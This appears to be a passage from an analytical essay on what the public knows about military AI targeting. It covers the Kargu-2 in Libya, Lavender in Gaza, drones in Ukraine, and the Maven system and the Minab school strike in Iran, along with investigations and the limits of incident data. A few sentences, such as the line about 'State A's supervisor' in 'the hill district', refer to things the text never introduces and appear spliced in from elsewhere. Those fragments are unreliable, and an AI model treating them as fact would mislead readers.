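In March 2021 the UN's panel of experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, described what many people took to be the first attack on human beings by an autonomous weapon. In 2020, forces allied with the Government of National Accord had pursued retreating enemy troops with drones and other weapons, which the panel said included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel said the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

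If that is right, the Kargu-2 selected its own targets and was an autonomous weapon. But the panel did not describe any particular attack in which it did so, or report what an operator did beforehand, how long a drone searched, or who was hurt. Wreckage identifies the model, so it is good evidence that somebody broke an embargo, but it cannot show whether the drone was selecting its own targets or a person was steering it when it crashed.

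STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the drone's machine-learning software. After the UN report, its chief executive said that the Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. The two statements are compatible if the software only navigates and tracks, but each served the company's interests at the time. A new administration replaced the Government of National Accord in the same month as the report. Without named victims or a dated attack, an investigator would have had little to start from. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) still lists the case among uses of autonomous weapons, but qualifies it with "reportedly".

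### Gaza: Lavender

Lavender is decision support software because it recommends people as targets and Israeli army officers decide whether to attack them. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from the Israeli magazine +972, which published the anonymous accounts of six intelligence officers in April 2024. They said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, often checking only that the target was a man, and one said he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

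State A's supervisor had almost exactly 20 seconds for each flag in the hill district. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

The army denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require independent checks even if its officers spend only 20 seconds on them. The six officers' accounts are more specific than the army's and broadly consistent with each other. But these officers chose to speak, and what they saw may not have been typical of every unit or every month of the war.

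They also said that before the army adopted the list, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had links to militant groups. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have had no such links. The number of civilian deaths cannot be calculated from this error rate, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and many of its strikes also killed people who were never on it, such as a target's family.

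Israel's army has a fact-finding body that examines exceptional incidents. An inquiry into a single strike can establish whether the man in the house was a militant. To find a fault in the list, investigators must also ask how his name was added and check other names added the same way.

### Ukraine: who picks the tank

Both sides in Ukraine use drones with AI. In the most common arrangement, a person still selects the target, which makes the drone closer to a guided missile than to a weapon that finds its own targets. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link during the last few hundred metres.

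The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, may go further. When Ukraine's defence ministry approved the drone in September 2023, it said the Scout recognises enemy equipment, even under camouflage, and sends the coordinates to a command post. By this account, people decide whether to attack. The following month, the manufacturer told journalists that the drone had also carried out attacks on its own, on a small scale. Human Rights Watch classes it as an autonomous weapon. The evidence for the attacks comes mainly from the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in promoting the drone, and there seems to have been no public inquiry into what they hit.

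Evidence about the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, also comes from wreckage. Ukrainian specialists found a commercial chip in it that is well suited to image recognition, and Russian videos show the word for a locked target on the operator's screen. The chip means that the weapon could have run recognition software, but neither the chip nor the videos establish whether the operator or the software picked the target first. Russia has said little beyond its general position on human control in Geneva.

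Some of the more believable testimony about these systems is unflattering. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, who says that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A developer has little reason to exaggerate that weakness, unless his competitors rely more on the technology.

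### Iran: Maven and the school in Minab

The war with Iran is unusual because American officials advertised the role of AI during the fighting. The US campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture. The system identifies and ranks targets, and suggests which unit should strike and with what. Anthropic's AI model Claude had been part of it since late 2024. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said the tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

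All of this is decision support. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike, but no official has published how long the reviews take. The pace of the campaign alone doesn't show that they were rushed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, 21 people working eight-hour shifts could have spent about half an hour on each target, while three people would have had about four minutes. Outsiders would need the staffing figures to know which case was closer to the truth.

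On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 150 people, most of them children, and some counts reach 175. A cruise missile flies to coordinates that people have given it, so the dispute is about how the school's coordinates got onto the target list.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, which ran the war, found that American maps did not show that the site had become a school, and that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on anonymous sources and former commanders,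 who thought the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had built up over decades. According to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and systems that should have shared the information were not connected.

These accounts agree that the information about the site was out of date, but they differ on whether software passed it along. If it did, "human error" and "an AI-generated list" would describe two stages of the same failure. Semafor adds that people would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. More time would not have helped if they checked the site against the same old records. Participants in the laboratory experiments had a similar problem when they had no independent information to check the machine's explanation against.

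The Pentagon has said little about the cause of the Iran school strike. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a television interviewer in March that "we're still investigating" and that the United States never targets civilians. Central Command would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role. An inquiry opened that month and interviewed service members, but by July its results were still unpublished and the military had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, a date unrelated to protecting sources or sensors, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

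### Disputes with the companies that supply the software

Some of what the public knows about military AI came out because a supplier or its staff objected to the work. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into the present system. According to Democracy Now!, Google withdrew in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over.

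The main documented dispute of 2026 was between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Klare wrote in May that the US military had barred the company for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others instead. According to the Lieber Institute, however, Anthropic had sought contract terms that restricted such uses of its technology. A defence ministry's resistance is easier to understand in the second account, because the company would be asking for a say in how the armed forces use a product they have bought, rather than only deciding what work it will do itself.

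The dispute made both sides' positions public, which seldom happens in contract negotiations, but it revealed much less about how the military used the model. A limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have stopped Claude from helping to rank targets in Iran, because people still had to approve the targets. Some readers nevertheless took the news to mean that the model was running the war. Defense One (2026) corrected a report that described a "Claude-based system" behind many core decisions, explaining that the model was one component of Maven.

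Suppliers may also know less than outsiders assume about how their products are used. Human Rights Watch argues that companies should investigate harm their products might contribute to, and do so more thoroughly in wartime. But once a model runs on a classified network, its maker may be unable to see what officers ask it or what they do with the answers. A contract could require the armed forces to give a record of both to auditors with security clearance. If the auditors could publish their conclusions, this would be more useful to the public than a promise of lawful use.

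### The duty to investigate

States must investigate credible allegations of war crimes by their own forces, as Human Rights Watch said of CIA drone strikes in a statement published by Common Dreams (2011). They must also prosecute if the evidence supports it. A strike on a school is not always a war crime. It may be an honest mistake or a reckless one, and usually nobody can tell which without an investigation, so the duty to investigate begins before there is proof. The text from the Geneva talks leaves each state to examine its own conduct.

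American commands have two procedures for examining possible civilian harm. In a civilian harm assessment, assessors judge whether a strike more likely than not killed or injured civilians, and why. A command investigation can follow or replace the assessment if the case is complex or someone may have broken the rules. For the three strikes on Yemen, the assessors used intelligence, imagery and public sources. The units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. The Department of War decided against voluntary payments in all three cases and gave no reason.

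The report's casualty figures also contain a careless error. For the strike near Saada, which hit a detention centre for migrants, the table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the text beneath it reverses the two figures. Only the table's version fits the total of 153.

Outside counts of the same campaign are higher:

| Source | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War | 153 | 243 |
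| Costs of War | 208 | 341 |
| Yemen Data Project | 238 | 467 |

The Costs of War project at Brown University drew on visits to several of the sites by Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group. The figures Turse quotes come from the Yemen Data Project. Part of the difference may disappear, since the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. Outside researchers can also be wrong, especially about whether a dead man was a fighter, and they cannot see the intelligence behind a strike, but they can talk to his neighbours.

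Militaries sometimes revise the findings of their internal inquiries. In 2025 the US command for Africa reopened the case of a 2018 air strike near El Burr, Somalia, after civil society groups sent it information. Assessors re-examined the video with new methods, interviewed more people and acknowledged the death of a teenage boy, in addition to the woman and child whose deaths the command had already admitted. The revision was possible because outsiders supplied evidence, the military had kept the footage, and someone had time to review it.

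The Pentagon has since made all of that less likely. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and it scrapped a database of civilian harm records, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre has also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. This could help nine people read many reports, but few staff would be left to notice if the assistant overlooked a witness's account. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that senior commanders had opposed the cuts and that by August 2026 the department was considering partly reversing them.

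Even a thorough internal inquiry may not satisfy the families in Minab. They did not choose the investigators and may be unable to question them. The findings may also stay secret for reasons the families cannot check. If the inquiry found human error, they would know that somebody made a mistake, but they would probably also want to know whether other schools were on the list.

Iran's government has further reasons for doubt, and it can benefit from the delay. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presented the unfinished review as part of the story of a massacre. That story became more plausible the longer American investigators took without explaining why, though they may simply have needed more time. If they conclude that nobody intended to hit a school, Iran can answer that they would have said so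 whether or not it was true.

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a neutral standing panel of experts created under Additional Protocol I, could help with this. It has been available since 1991 to inquire into serious violations, but it needs the consent of the states concerned, and they have hardly ever given it. A government that expects the evidence to embarrass it has reason to refuse, though one confident of its case might gain from accepting.

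### Leaks, failures and advertising

Outsiders learn about these systems when an officer leaks information, something goes badly wrong, or someone wants to sell or praise the technology. Each route favours certain kinds of information. Officers are more likely to talk to a reporter if what they saw troubled them. A strike that kills one misidentified man in a car may never make the news, unlike one that kills more than 150 people in a school. The chief executive of Palantir said in 2024 that Maven had "really changed the history of the world", a claim that Lawfare dismisses as corporate hyperbole.

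These distortions carry over into databases of AI incidents. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that algorithmic recommendations contributed to the attack on the school. Software wrote this entry from a press article while the cause was still in dispute, so it is not an independent finding, though it looks like one. A count of such entries would measure press coverage and might include the same uncertain claim several times.

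Even accurate reports of failures cannot give an error rate, because outsiders know neither how many errors stayed hidden nor how many recommendations there were. Two invented systems show how misleading this can be:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 500 |
| Wrong recommendations that led to a strike | 50 | 25 |
| Share of those errors that become public | 10% | 20% |
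| Errors that outsiders hear about | 5 | 5 |
| Actual error rate | 0.5% | 5% |

A newspaper reader would think the two systems are equally dangerous, even though Y's recommendations are ten times as likely to lead to a wrongful strike. The reader also would not learn about the mistakes that supervisors caught, so could not judge whether human review was working.

In Pentagon data from 2024, quoted by Livingstone, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions such as poor weather, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. These figures are now old, and they measure how well objects in images are identified, not how often strikes hit the wrong place. Strike errors also depend on the reviewers, the maps and the age of the intelligence, so the Minab strike could have happened even if the software had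 recognised every object correctly.

To estimate a system's error rate, somebody would have to draw a random sample of all its recommendations, including those that people rejected, and find out afterwards which were right. Only the armed forces have the full list of recommendations. If the officers who spoke to +972 told the truth, Israel's army checked a sample of Lavender's names before relying on it, and the public knows the result because those officers broke the rules to reveal it.
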